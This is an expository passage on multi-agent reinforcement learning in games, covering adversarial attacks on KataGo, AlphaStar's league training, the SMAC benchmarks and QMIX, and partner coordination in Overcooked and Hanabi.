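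The transformer's losses rule out convolution as the only cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. An opponent with the same strength and the same way of judging positions gives an agent little reason to explore unusual ones. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) complicates this explanation, because its two networks for full-sized Go were trained on a million games between humans, without self-play. On 24 games from the original adversary, the ordinary convolutional network had an "attack probability" of 70%, compared with 24% for a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. A network can therefore have trouble with rings without having learned from self-play, perhaps because rings are also rare in human games. The mixed design looks promising, but the test used old games, and Tseng and colleagues' defended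 networks also did well against old attacks before they faced new ones.

KataGo has since moved to transformers. According to KataGo's training site, the first version to support them came out in July 2026, and self-play began to switch to them in late August. Its highest-rated network is now a transformer. These ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so they cannot show whether the new networks resist the ring attack. Training an attacker against them would test this directly. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview with KataGo's creator, lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

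Tseng and colleagues also suggest training methods designed to approach an equilibrium more reliably than ordinary self-play, such as PSRO, which keeps a growing pool of policies, and regularised Nash dynamics, which DeepNash used to learn the board game Stratego. Another option is to let the program keep learning while under attack, since all the attacks above were against frozen networks.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

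A program's win rate against its usual opponents depends on how often they reach the positions it misjudges. Suppose a ring appears in one game in 10,000, and KataGo loses every such game but would otherwise have won. Its overall win rate falls by 0.01 percentage points, too little to show up in most ratings. An opponent that can create a ring in every game would beat KataGo every time. The zero-sum guarantee would cover this opponent too only if self-play had brought KataGo to an equilibrium, and KataGo's strength against its usual opponents does not measure how far it still is from one.

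Handicaps, the extra stones a weaker Go player may start with, show how large the difference can be. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone advantage. He lost the first and won the other two (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) reported that the two stones were worth a lead of about 17 points. In the second game, Shin protected this lead with an opening that quickly settled a large part of the board. KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, while Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move. Pelrine used the ring attack to beat a KataGo bot that started with nine extra stones. The matches used different versions and conditions, so the handicaps are not directly comparable, but a professional who received nine stones would normally beat any opponent.

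Such positions seem almost never to arise when both players are trying to play good Go. Many amateurs and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 to practise and to analyse their games, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before their attack. The ring hardly matters for practice and analysis, where a program's average strength is the more useful measure. It does matter against an opponent who is looking for mistakes, and anyone can now learn how to exploit it from published games.

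Rarity may also help explain why self-play did not remove the weakness, since two copies of KataGo misjudge the same rings and neither has learned to aim for them. But rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because in the nine-round experiment the network faced the attack in a large share of its training games and still lost to new versions of it.

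## StarCraft: one game used as a cooperative and as a competitive test

KataGo learned by playing against itself, and its weaknesses became known only when other researchers trained attackers to find them. One team working on the video game StarCraft II included such attackers in the training. Another team used the same game to study cooperation by giving each soldier in an army its own learning agent, while a fixed script controlled the enemy.

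StarCraft II is a strategy game, usually for two players. Each player gathers resources, constructs buildings and raises an army, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Players act in real time and can see only the enemy units that their own units can see. A game lasts about ten minutes.

### AlphaStar and its league of opponents

DeepMind's program AlphaStar plays the full game. One neural network controls a whole side, from its economy to individual soldiers, and chooses among about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. AlphaStar receives a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so the game is zero-sum (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

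Self-play can go in circles in StarCraft, as it can in rock-paper-scissors, because each kind of army beats some kinds and loses to others. The team therefore trained twelve agents together in a "league" and regularly added frozen copies of them as further opponents. By the end, the league had produced almost 900 players. The twelve learning agents had three different jobs:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, tried to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against the latest main agents and 50% against the whole pool. The rest were mainly against old opponents that they could no longer beat.
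- Three main exploiters played only against current and past main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters played against the whole pool, to find strategies that nobody in it could beat.

When drawing opponents from the pool, an agent usually favoured those it beat least often. Gavin and Bronz later used the same kind of rule for their drones. The agent never drew opponents that it always beat.

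DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares an exploiter to a friend who practises one particular strategy to expose a player's flaws, so an exploiter does not have to be a good all-round player. In a simplified version of the training, with one map and one race, main agents trained without exploiters reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. On the usual rating scale, a 284-point lead means the agents trained with both kinds of exploiter would win about 84% of games against those trained with neither.

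The simplified tests also show that a good overall rating can hide a weakness. Agents trained only against the latest versions reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of agents that also trained against older ones. But their lowest win rate against any past version averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the agents that also trained against older versions.

AlphaStar needed human data as well as the league. Before any reinforcement learning, the network learned to imitate humans from 971,000 recorded games, and this alone placed it above 84% of human players. Without human data, the simplified training produced an agent with a rating of 149, well below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. During reinforcement learning, AlphaStar also received a penalty for drifting from the imitated policy and, in some games, extra reward for following a human player's building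 plan. Its training objective was therefore not purely zero-sum, although the game is.

AlphaStar also used centralised training. During training, the part of the program that estimated the chance of winning used both players' observations, while the policy used only its own player's. In one test, removing the opponent's observations from this estimate cut the agent's win rate from 82% to 22%.

The final version played anonymously on the game's official online server, where it ranked above 99.8% of active players and reached the top league, Grandmaster, with all three races. It played only 30 games per race, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games do not directly measure how much a human could exploit it by playing it repeatedly. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player, told DeepMind that some of its weaknesses were still visible. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training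 Method for StarCraft II* later gave the exploiters specific goals, which made them much better at finding weaknesses in the main agents and the whole league.

### Why a battle can be a cooperative problem

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, drops the economy and keeps only the battles. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, introduced it as a standard test for cooperative agents. Its differences from AlphaStar go well beyond the reward:

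| | AlphaStar | SMAC |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The full game | A single battle |
| Control | One network for each side | One agent for each unit |
| Reward | Win, draw or loss | One team reward for damage, kills and winning |
| Opponent in training | A league of learning agents and their frozen copies | A fixed script |
| Extra information in training | The opponent's observations | The state of every unit on the map |
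| Messages between agents | None needed, since one network controls the side | None |

Each SMAC agent observes units within a limited distance and can move, stop or attack an enemy in range. It has no message channel, but it can observe the last actions of nearby teammates. Good teams concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time without wasting shots on a unit that is already dying. They also learn "kiting", in which a unit with a long-range weapon retreats from a pursuer and stops only to shoot.

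SMAC is a cooperative problem because the enemy does not learn. Let *u* be the team's joint action, *e* the enemy's action and μ the script. The probability that the battle moves from state *s* to state s′ is

P_μ(s′ | s, u) = Σ μ(e | s) P(s′ | s, u, e)

where the sum is over the enemy's possible actions. Since μ never changes, neither does P_μ, and the enemy is as much a part of the environment as the terrain. The only agents left are the teammates, who all receive the same reward, so this is a common-payoff game. The best possible team policy is a best response to that script and may do badly against any other enemy.

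Samvelyan and colleagues preferred cooperative problems partly because researchers don't have to choose which opponents to evaluate against. SMAC still has a scripted opponent, however, so whoever wrote the script has made that choice for everyone who uses the test.

The script is also simpler than SMAC's creators believed. They described the enemy as the game's built-in AI, set to a high difficulty. *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lightweight copy of the benchmark, reports that on three maps, changing the difficulty left the rewards of agents that acted at random identical to at least ten decimal places. Removing the built-in AI also changed nothing. The enemy units were following a single order in the map file to march to a certain point and attack anything they met on the way.

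The team reward does not exactly match winning. In the usual settings, given in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a kill adds 10 and a victory adds 200, on top of the reward for damage. On one SMAClite map, a trained team left the enemy's healer alive until last because it could earn more reward by damaging healed enemies again. The team averaged a return of 24.6, above the intended maximum of 20. The original SMAC subtracts reward when enemies heal, so this tactic would not raise the return there. Researchers normally report the win rate instead of the reward.

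### How QMIX lets each agent choose alone

A team that shares a reward would ideally compare all its joint actions, but there are usually too many. On the SMAC map where five marines fight six, each marine has 12 actions, so the team has 12⁵ = 248,832 joint actions. Each agent also has only its own observations during the battle.

The algorithm QMIX handles both problems through centralised training with decentralised execution. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent *i* a network that computes a value Qᵢ for each of its actions from what that agent has observed and done. During training, a mixing function *f* combines the values of the chosen actions into one estimate of the team's return:

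Q_tot = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ), with ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

The condition means that Q_tot never falls when one agent's value rises, so the agents can maximise Q_tot by choosing separately. If they start from any joint action and switch, one at a time, to the action with their own highest value, each switch raises one Qᵢ or leaves it the same. It does not affect the others, so Q_tot cannot fall. The joint action they reach by choosing alone therefore has a Q_tot at least as high as any other. In the battle of five marines against six, the agents compare 5 × 12 = 60 values instead of 248,832.

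The mixing function is itself a small neural network with no negative weights. A further network sets those weights from the full state of the battle, so an agent's value can count for more in some situations than in others. Training works as it does for the deep Q-networks that played Pong, except that there is one target for the whole team:

target = r + γ max Q_tot(next step)

Here *r* is the team's reward. Adjusting Q_tot towards the target also adjusts every agent's network, so each agent learns what its own actions contributed. After training, the agents no longer need the mixing function.

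An earlier method, value decomposition networks (VDN), simply adds the agents' values. A game with two actions shows what this leaves out:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 1 | 8 |

When agent 1 switches from A to B, the team gains 1 if agent 2 plays A and 7 if agent 2 plays B. A sum of per-agent values would have to add the same amount in both cases. The closest such sum gives −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5 for AA, AB, BA and BB, which identifies the best joint action but gets all four values wrong. QMIX can represent this game exactly because B is the better action for each agent, whatever the other plays.

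If the 0 becomes a 2, QMIX fails too. Agent 1 should then play A when agent 2 plays A, and B when agent 2 plays B, so neither action is always better. The coin-matching game has the same structure. Concentrated fire shares it to some extent, because the best target for one soldier depends on which targets the others are choosing at that moment.

On SMAC, QMIX learned faster and won more often than VDN, independent Q-learning and COMA, which trains each agent's policy with a central estimate of the team's return. QMIX's advantage was largest on the harder maps and on those with several types of unit.

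### Why QMIX needs a shared reward

The target contains a single reward *r*, so QMIX has no place for agents that want different things. Suppose a researcher used one Q_tot for both armies in a zero-sum battle and added their rewards. At every step the sum would be

r = R + (−R) = 0

Every joint action would have a return of zero, so an estimate of zero everywhere would be perfectly accurate and the agents would have nothing to learn from. The same happens in ordinary Pong when the two players' rewards cancel out. Using only one army's reward would not help either, because every agent in the mix learns to raise Q_tot, and the enemy soldiers would therefore learn to lose.

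QMIX can still control one side of a contest by treating the other as part of the environment, but that treatment is exact only if the opponent is fixed, like a script. After training, a QMIX agent always takes the action with the highest value, so its policy is deterministic. Rashid and colleagues point out that some deterministic policy is optimal as long as the environment is not adversarial, but a learning opponent can exploit a deterministic policy. In matching pennies, for example, it can learn to beat a player who always shows the same side.

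### Policies that see only the clock

By 2022, algorithms were winning nearly every game on most SMAC maps. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) asked how much of this success depended on the agents' observations. They trained teams with QMIX and with MAPPO, the centrally trained algorithm from the earlier comparison of independent learners. The policies received only the time step and the agent's own identity, so they could only replay a plan, whatever happened in the game.

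These teams did worse overall than teams with normal observations, but on many maps they still did well. With MAPPO, the team found no difference between the two on four maps, one of which has 24 units on each side. On others, such as 27 marines against 30, the teams without observations won less often but still had high win rates. The approach failed outright with both algorithms on only four maps:

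- five marines against six
- six hydralisks, which shoot from a distance, against eight zealots, which fight hand to hand
- six zealots against 24 small, fast zerglings in a narrow corridor
- three stalkers and five zealots against three stalkers and six zealots

A memorised plan can work because SMAC battles barely vary. Both armies always have the same units in the same starting positions, and the enemy follows the same order. If the agents repeat their actions, the battle mostly repeats. This lack of variation also weakens SMAC as a test of acting on local information, since agents that follow the same plan and know the current timestep have little information to exchange.

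Ellis and colleagues' new version, SMACv2, randomizes unit types and starting positions before each battle. It also gives each unit type its real sight and attack range, except that attack range has a minimum. With these changes, policies without observations failed on every map. QMIX and MAPPO won roughly half their battles against armies of equal size, but very few when their 20 units fought 23. MAPPO did almost exactly as well as its independent version, which suggests it gained little from the central information.

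An optional extra makes cooperation depend on sharing information, which ordinary SMAC hardly tests. Only the first agent to spot an enemy can be sure of seeing it later. In the hardest setting, its teammates never see that enemy, even at close range. Six agents fight five enemies without a message channel, so they can share what they know only through their movements and attacks. QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of these battles when all agents could see the enemies, but did poorly in the hardest setting.

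SMACv2 changed the armies but kept the scripted enemy.

### Mixed scripts in SMAC-Hard

The marching order has a flaw that agents can exploit. *SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that enemy soldiers that reach their destination without meeting anyone may stay there. Teams learn to hide at first and then attack the stranded soldiers one at a time. Many algorithms win this way on the map where three stalkers and five zealots fight three stalkers and six zealots.

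The researchers first tested two simple enemy scripts on the map where ten marines fight eleven. Enemies shoot the nearest marine under one script and the weakest under the other. After two million steps of training, QMIX and MAPPO won all or nearly all battles against either script. When the script was picked at random for each battle, QMIX won 36.9% and MAPPO 39.4%.

The two scripts call for opposite responses. If enemies shoot the nearest marine, a wounded marine should retreat. If they shoot the weakest, the wounded marine should step forward to draw their fire while the others attack. A team facing the mixture has to work out which script it is facing, or compromise between the two responses. The team is still playing a common-payoff game, because the random choice of script is a hidden part of the environment and neither script learns.

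SMAC-Hard uses a variety of scripts written by a language model. On the original SMAC, nearly every algorithm reaches a win rate close to 100% within ten million steps, so the scores barely distinguish them. After the same amount of training on SMAC-Hard, the win rates differed widely. The table gives them in per cent for four of the five algorithms. QPLEX is another value-decomposition method, and HAPPO is related to MAPPO.

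| Battle | QMIX | QPLEX | MAPPO | HAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines against 3 | 99 | 4 | 100 | 44 |
| 25 marines against 25 | 78 | 0 | 46 | 21 |
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 34 | 50 | 94 | 0 |
| Two equal armies of 10 units, each with a healer | 99 | 95 | 33 | 88 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 stalkers and 6 zealots | 0 | 0 | 16 | 26 |
| 2 marines against 1 zealot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

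The best algorithm changes from map to map. Some of the low win rates are probably due more to failed training than to a difficult enemy, since QPLEX won 95% of the battles between armies of ten but only 4% of those between three marines on each side. The cause is clearer in the last row, where the zealot behaves differently than in the original SMAC. In the original, it turns on whichever marine is shooting, so two marines can win by taking turns shooting. In SMAC-Hard, it keeps chasing the same marine, which has to run without a mistake while the other one shoots.

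Deng and colleagues also tested teams trained on the original SMAC against the new scripts. On 12 of the 23 maps, all four algorithms tested lost every battle. On the maps with three stalkers against three, four and five zealots, two of the algorithms won more often as the number of zealots rose. QPLEX won 36%, 51% and 86% of battles, and MAPPO won 41%, 45% and 54%. A team can beat the original script by attacking directly when it faces three zealots, but against more it has to learn kiting, which also works when the zealots behave differently. The other two algorithms did not follow this pattern, as QMIX did best against four zealots and HAPPO won no battles against four or five.

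These low scores may not be due to the scripts alone, because the researchers also rebuilt the environment to allow two players. Testing the old teams in the rebuilt environment against the original script would show how much each change contributed.

### Two learning teams in StarCraft+

*StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) brings back an opponent that learns. In its paired mode, one algorithm trains one army while another trains the opposing army, and each army has its own reward. This is close to a team zero-sum game, but both armies receive a penalty for a draw, as the sumo robots did, so the rewards do not always sum to zero.

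The researchers tested eight algorithms against each other and against themselves on seven maps with equal armies. Win rates rose and fell during training as each side adapted to the other. DOP, which learns policies directly but uses value decomposition to evaluate them, led on four maps for most of the training, and QMIX led on two.

Li and colleagues contrast these fluctuating results with the near-perfect win rates on SMAC. Part of that difference arises because a battle has at most one winner, so the average win rate over all pairings cannot exceed 50%, however good the algorithms are. Like the win rates in competitive Pong, these win rates measure an algorithm's strength only relative to its opponents.

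In the unequal battle, COMA, the weakest algorithm in the equal battles, controlled six marines against five, and nearly every opposing algorithm failed, including DOP. Learned teams can win with five marines against six controlled by SMAC's script, so those wins probably depend on mistakes that even a weak learning opponent stops making.

In a second, mixed mode, the enemy in each battle is picked at random from nine fixed policies, eight trained by the different algorithms and one scripted. Win rates rose steadily in this mode, as one would expect when the opponents no longer change. DOP's win rate reached about 80% on average over ten maps, but no algorithm won more than 50% of battles with five marines against six.

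The researchers also tested whether paired and mixed training help against other opponents, by having teams from each mode play teams trained only against the script. Teams from both modes won more of these matches than the script-trained teams did, and the paired-mode teams did slightly better than the mixed-mode teams. This supports training against varied opponents, but teams that have only met one script are weak opponents for such a test. The small difference between the two modes is also hard to interpret, because paired training ran for ten million steps and mixed training for two million.

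### SMAC results in 2026

Researchers still use the original test, usually alongside newer ones. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* calls SMAC a standard testbed and uses it with SMACv2. In *MARPO* (2026), Wu, Gan and colleagues test a new algorithm on SMAC, SMACv2 and SMAC-Hard. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes three SMAC-Hard maps with mixed scripts in its tests. In November 2026, *SLICR* extended SMAC-Hard with enemy teams that were trained by VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, another value-decomposition method, and then frozen.

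A high win rate on the original SMAC is now weak evidence for a new algorithm, because other algorithms also achieve one and, on many maps, a team can do so without observing the enemy. Results on SMACv2 are better evidence that agents use their observations, and results on SMAC-Hard are better evidence that they can handle more than one kind of enemy. But a frozen team in a pool of opponents can't adapt any more than a script can. Both SMAC-Hard and StarCraft+ let a learning algorithm control the enemy, so researchers could use them to train attackers against a frozen team, as they did with KataGo.

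Changing the enemy also doesn't test whether agents can work with new teammates. In the usual SMAC test, every agent fights beside the partners it trained with, so a team that beat every possible enemy might still fail if one of its members came from another training run.

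## Overcooked and Hanabi: what agents learn from a shared reward

Researchers have mostly used two other common-payoff games, Overcooked and Hanabi, to test how well agents play with new partners, including people. In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen, and in Hanabi, card players help each other with a limited number of hints.

### What a partner's mistake costs

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small game trees to explain why an agent that beats strangers may still work badly with them. In both trees, an AI agent chooses left or right, then a human does the same, and the agent assumes that the human will play perfectly.

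In the zero-sum tree, the human wants the agent's reward to be as low as possible. The agent goes right, expecting the human to hold it to 3, but the human makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the common-payoff tree, both players want a high reward. The agent goes left, where the pair can get 8, but the human again makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result in the tree.

The agent reasoned the same way in both trees, but 3 was the least it could get after going right in the first, and 8 was the most it could get after going left in the second. An agent that plans for perfect play can only gain from an opponent's mistakes and only lose from a partner's, so it benefits from knowing how its partner actually plays. If the human errs with probability *p*, going left in the second tree is worth 8 − 7*p* on average. At *p* = 0.5 that is 4.5, so an agent that knew this would prefer any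 branch with a guaranteed reward of 5.

### Overcooked with simulated and real people

To test the argument, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks move around a small grid, put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both receive 20 for each soup. The cooks can see the whole kitchen and have no message channel. The team designed five kitchens:

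- Cramped Room, where the cooks easily get in each other's way
- Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook is better placed for a different part of the work
- Coordination Ring, where the cooks have to travel around a loop without blocking each other
- Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make and serve a soup alone
- Counter Circuit, where passing onions over a counter is faster than carrying them around it

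The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and split them in half. They trained one network on each half to imitate what a person would do next. A "human-aware" agent trained with the first imitator, and the second stood in for a person in the tests. The other agents trained by self-play or in a population, where several agents train together and copies of the best ones replace the worst.

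The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the simulated person, with whom the human-aware agent did far better. The simulated person's clumsiness explains only part of the drop, because an agent trained with that same partner scored much higher. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only one of the two pots, and waited beside it while their partner filled the other. In Coordination Ring, they played as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept colliding with anyone who didn't.

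Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The human-aware agent scored significantly higher overall, beating both other types in three kitchens and roughly matching the better of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people, unlike the imitator, learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the imitator was also a poor model of human play, so practising with it helped the human-aware agent less.

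The experiment does not establish why the human-aware agent did better. The agent may have benefited because its training partner imitated people, or because that partner acted more erratically than a self-play partner and so exposed it to a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely but could not rule it out. Later work on Overcooked gives it considerable support.

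### How a hint becomes a private code

The cooks in Overcooked can see everything, but Hanabi depends on hidden information. Each of the two to five players holds their cards facing outwards and sees every hand except their own. Together they build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, so the maximum score is 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of the group's hint tokens to name a colour or a number and point out every matching card in one partner's hand. The group regains a token when a player discards a card, and loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that does not fit.

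A hint differs from cheap talk because it uses up a token and has to be true. A player can usually choose among several true hints, so the choice itself can carry information. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI research, reports that many earlier programs relied on fixed rules and conventions, such as treating a hinted card as playable.

Self-play produces conventions that are harder to guess. Suppose an agent happens to give red hints slightly more often when its partner's newest card is playable. The partner then earns more by playing its newest card after a red hint, even if that card is not red. This makes a red hint more useful in that situation, so the agent gives it more often. After enough games, "red" reliably means "play your newest card". Carroll and colleagues describe Hanabi agents that used red and yellow hints in this way, and *Improving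 Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a blue hint that means "play the first card from the left".

The rules of Hanabi don't favour red over blue, so each training run can settle on a different code. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, measured the effect in two-player Hanabi. Agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 24.53 with copies of themselves, 15.63 with agents from other runs, and 13.60 with bots trained on a large collection of human games. In Kuhn poker, by contrast, equilibrium policies from separate runs are interchangeable.

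### Other-play: shuffling the colours

Other-play, the method with which Hu and colleagues solved the lever game, removes such codes by using the symmetries of a game, which are the ways of relabelling it that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In Hanabi, any reordering of the five colours is a symmetry, which gives 5! = 120 relabellings. Training then works as follows:

1. At the start of each game, the program draws a random relabelling for each player.
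2. Each player observes and acts through its own relabelling, so a card that is red to one player may be blue to the other.
3. Both players learn from the shared score as usual.

If an agent uses "red" to mean "play your newest card", its partner now sees the hint as red in only one game in five, so the code no longer helps. A rule such as "play the card that the hint points out" works under any relabelling.

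Ordinary self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected return of the two policies together. Other-play maximises the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all symmetries φ. Relabelling both players in the same way changes nothing, so for any symmetry φ′

J(π₁, φ(π₂)) = J(φ′(π₁), φ′(φ(π₂)))

If the program draws φ and φ′ at random, each player on the right gets an independent random relabelling. The training score therefore equals the expected score of two strangers who learned the same policy but made their arbitrary choices separately.

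Other-play requires the designer to know the game's symmetries in advance, and it removes only conventions that depend on them. Shuffling the colours does not change a rule such as "any colour hint means play your newest card", so agents can still learn it, and another training run may adopt a different rule of this kind. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that other-play agents averaged 23.98 points with copies of themselves, 17.36 when all three players came from different runs, and 12.18 with bots that imitated human players.

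Off-belief learning, the alternative proposed there, trains an agent to interpret its partner's past actions as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them. If the reference policy acts at random, the choice of a hint carries no hidden meaning, so the agent can use only what the hint literally states. The next round of training uses the resulting policy as its reference, so conventions build up from the same starting point in every run. In Chirra and colleagues' two-player tests, agents trained for four rounds averaged 24.12 points with copies of themselves, 23.76 with agents from other runs and 19.70 with the bots trained on human games.

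A simpler change is to give self-play agents a larger bonus for varying their actions. These agents scored almost as well with agents from other runs (24.43 on average) as with their own copies (24.48). But with the bots trained on human games they averaged only 11.64, less than ordinary self-play agents did. High scores between runs of one method can therefore mean that every run learned the same unusual conventions.

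Independent teams would also write their programs differently, which cross-play between runs of one program does not test. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained other-play agents on Yokai, a game in which players secretly look at face-down cards and try to group them by colour. They used 22 versions of the code, which differed in details such as network type and learning-rate schedule, and discarded 11 whose agents did badly even when paired with copies of themselves. Among the rest, agents from separate runs of the same version scored 4.89 on average, and agents from different versions scored 4.85. For this method and game, separate runs were a fair substitute for separate programs. But one team wrote all the versions, and independent teams might disagree about which symmetries to use.

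### Fictitious co-play: partners of varied skill

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, prepare an agent for strangers by giving it many different partners. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, and save each one before training, when it reaches half of its final reward, and at the end. This gives 96 partners.
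2. Freeze these partners and train a new agent to earn the highest average reward with all of them.

Partners from separate runs follow different conventions, and versions saved at different points in training have different levels of skill. Because the partners no longer learn, the new agent has to adapt to them. The old versions stand in for less skilled partners here, whereas competitive training uses them to keep agents from cycling through the same strategies.

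The old versions mattered most. In Overcooked, Strouse and colleagues compared the full method with one that used only fully trained partners. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game:

| Test partner | All three versions in training | Fully trained partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated person | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents not met in training | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

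In a study with 114 people, teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups on average than teams with any other type of agent, and people preferred it as a partner. It used both pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents used one pot much more than the other.

The agent even outperformed a human-aware agent trained with Carroll and colleagues' method. That comparison may understate how much human data helps, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen, compared with about 16 in the earlier study.

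### Unfamiliar situations or incompatible conventions

An agent can fail with a new partner even if their conventions agree. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob sees the bulb and names the animal. He can always answer correctly by checking whether the number is odd or even, whichever button Alice prefers. Self-play agents still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only about the buttons that its own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random answered correctly with every partner.

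Gessler and colleagues suspected that the same thing happened in Overcooked. They trained ten self-play agents, recorded games between all pairs of them, and used situations from those games as starting points for further self-play. No agent trained with another run's agent, but each practised from situations that a stranger might cause. The table gives average rewards:

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, own partner | Ordinary self-play, other runs | Extra starting points, own partner | Extra starting points, other runs |
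|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures in Overcooked come mostly from unfamiliar situations, so the game is a poor test of zero-shot coordination. The evidence is strong for Forced Coordination, where the gap fell from 61 points to about 8, but weaker for Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, where gaps of 71 and 44 points remained. The result also suggests another explanation for fictitious co-play's success, which is that untrained and half-trained partners may have helped so much because they create many odd situations.

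Cross-play is a limited measure of how well agents will work with people. In the first row, agents from different runs worked together almost perfectly in Cramped Room, but in the same kitchen Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents had done worse with people than the human-aware agent.

### Six harder kitchens

OvercookedV2, the new version of the game, restricts what each cook can see and changes the recipe at random. Often only one cook can see the recipe. Serving the right soup earns 20 and serving the wrong one loses 20. There are three types of kitchen, each with two layouts:

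- In Grounded Coordination, the cook who knows the recipe can press a button that shows it to the other for a small penalty. Self-play agents avoid the penalty by inventing a code, such as placing a certain ingredient on the counter.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no such button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was right. Strangers have to work out a code during the game.
- In Demo Cook, the informed cook can show the recipe only by starting to make it.

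Neither other-play nor fictitious co-play came close to the scores that self-play agents reached with their own partners:

| Kitchen | Self-play, own partner | Self-play, other runs | Other-play, other runs | Fictitious co-play, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 | −55 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 | −12 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time, simple | 145 | −81 | −3 | 6 |
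| Test-Time, wide | 194 | −30 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 62 | 13 |

Negative scores mean that the pairs kept serving the wrong soup. Extra starting points helped a lot only in the simple Demo Cook kitchen, where they raised the score with strangers from 36 to 112, so the new kitchens test more than how well agents handle unfamiliar situations.

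Other-play shuffled the ingredients, which makes a fixed code useless but does not teach agents to build a new one during a game. Fictitious co-play had smaller gaps between familiar and unfamiliar partners, but mainly because its agents scored poorly with everyone, averaging 64 with their own copies in the simple Grounded Coordination kitchen. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small pool of partners and note that a larger one might help. They concluded that the field needed new algorithms that can adapt during play.

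### Training on varied partners and varied kitchens

One response is to vary the kitchen as well as the partner. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained six partners by self-play in randomly generated kitchens and kept early, middle and late versions of each. They trained a new agent with these partners, again in random kitchens. The agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner will do. The agent performed clearly worse without this task.

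The agent never trained in the five original kitchens, but it scored higher there on average than fictitious co-play and other methods whose agents had trained in each of them. In 100 further kitchens that were new to every agent, the methods that train in a single kitchen failed. Zhang and colleagues also had 73 people play with the agents in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The new agent earned the highest average reward with these players, who rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating than the others.

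The agent responded to its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the upper pot needed one more onion and the nearer pot needed two. With a skilled partner, the agent usually chose the nearer pot and left the partner to add the last onion to the upper one. With a beginner, it tended to walk to the upper pot so that at least one soup would start cooking.

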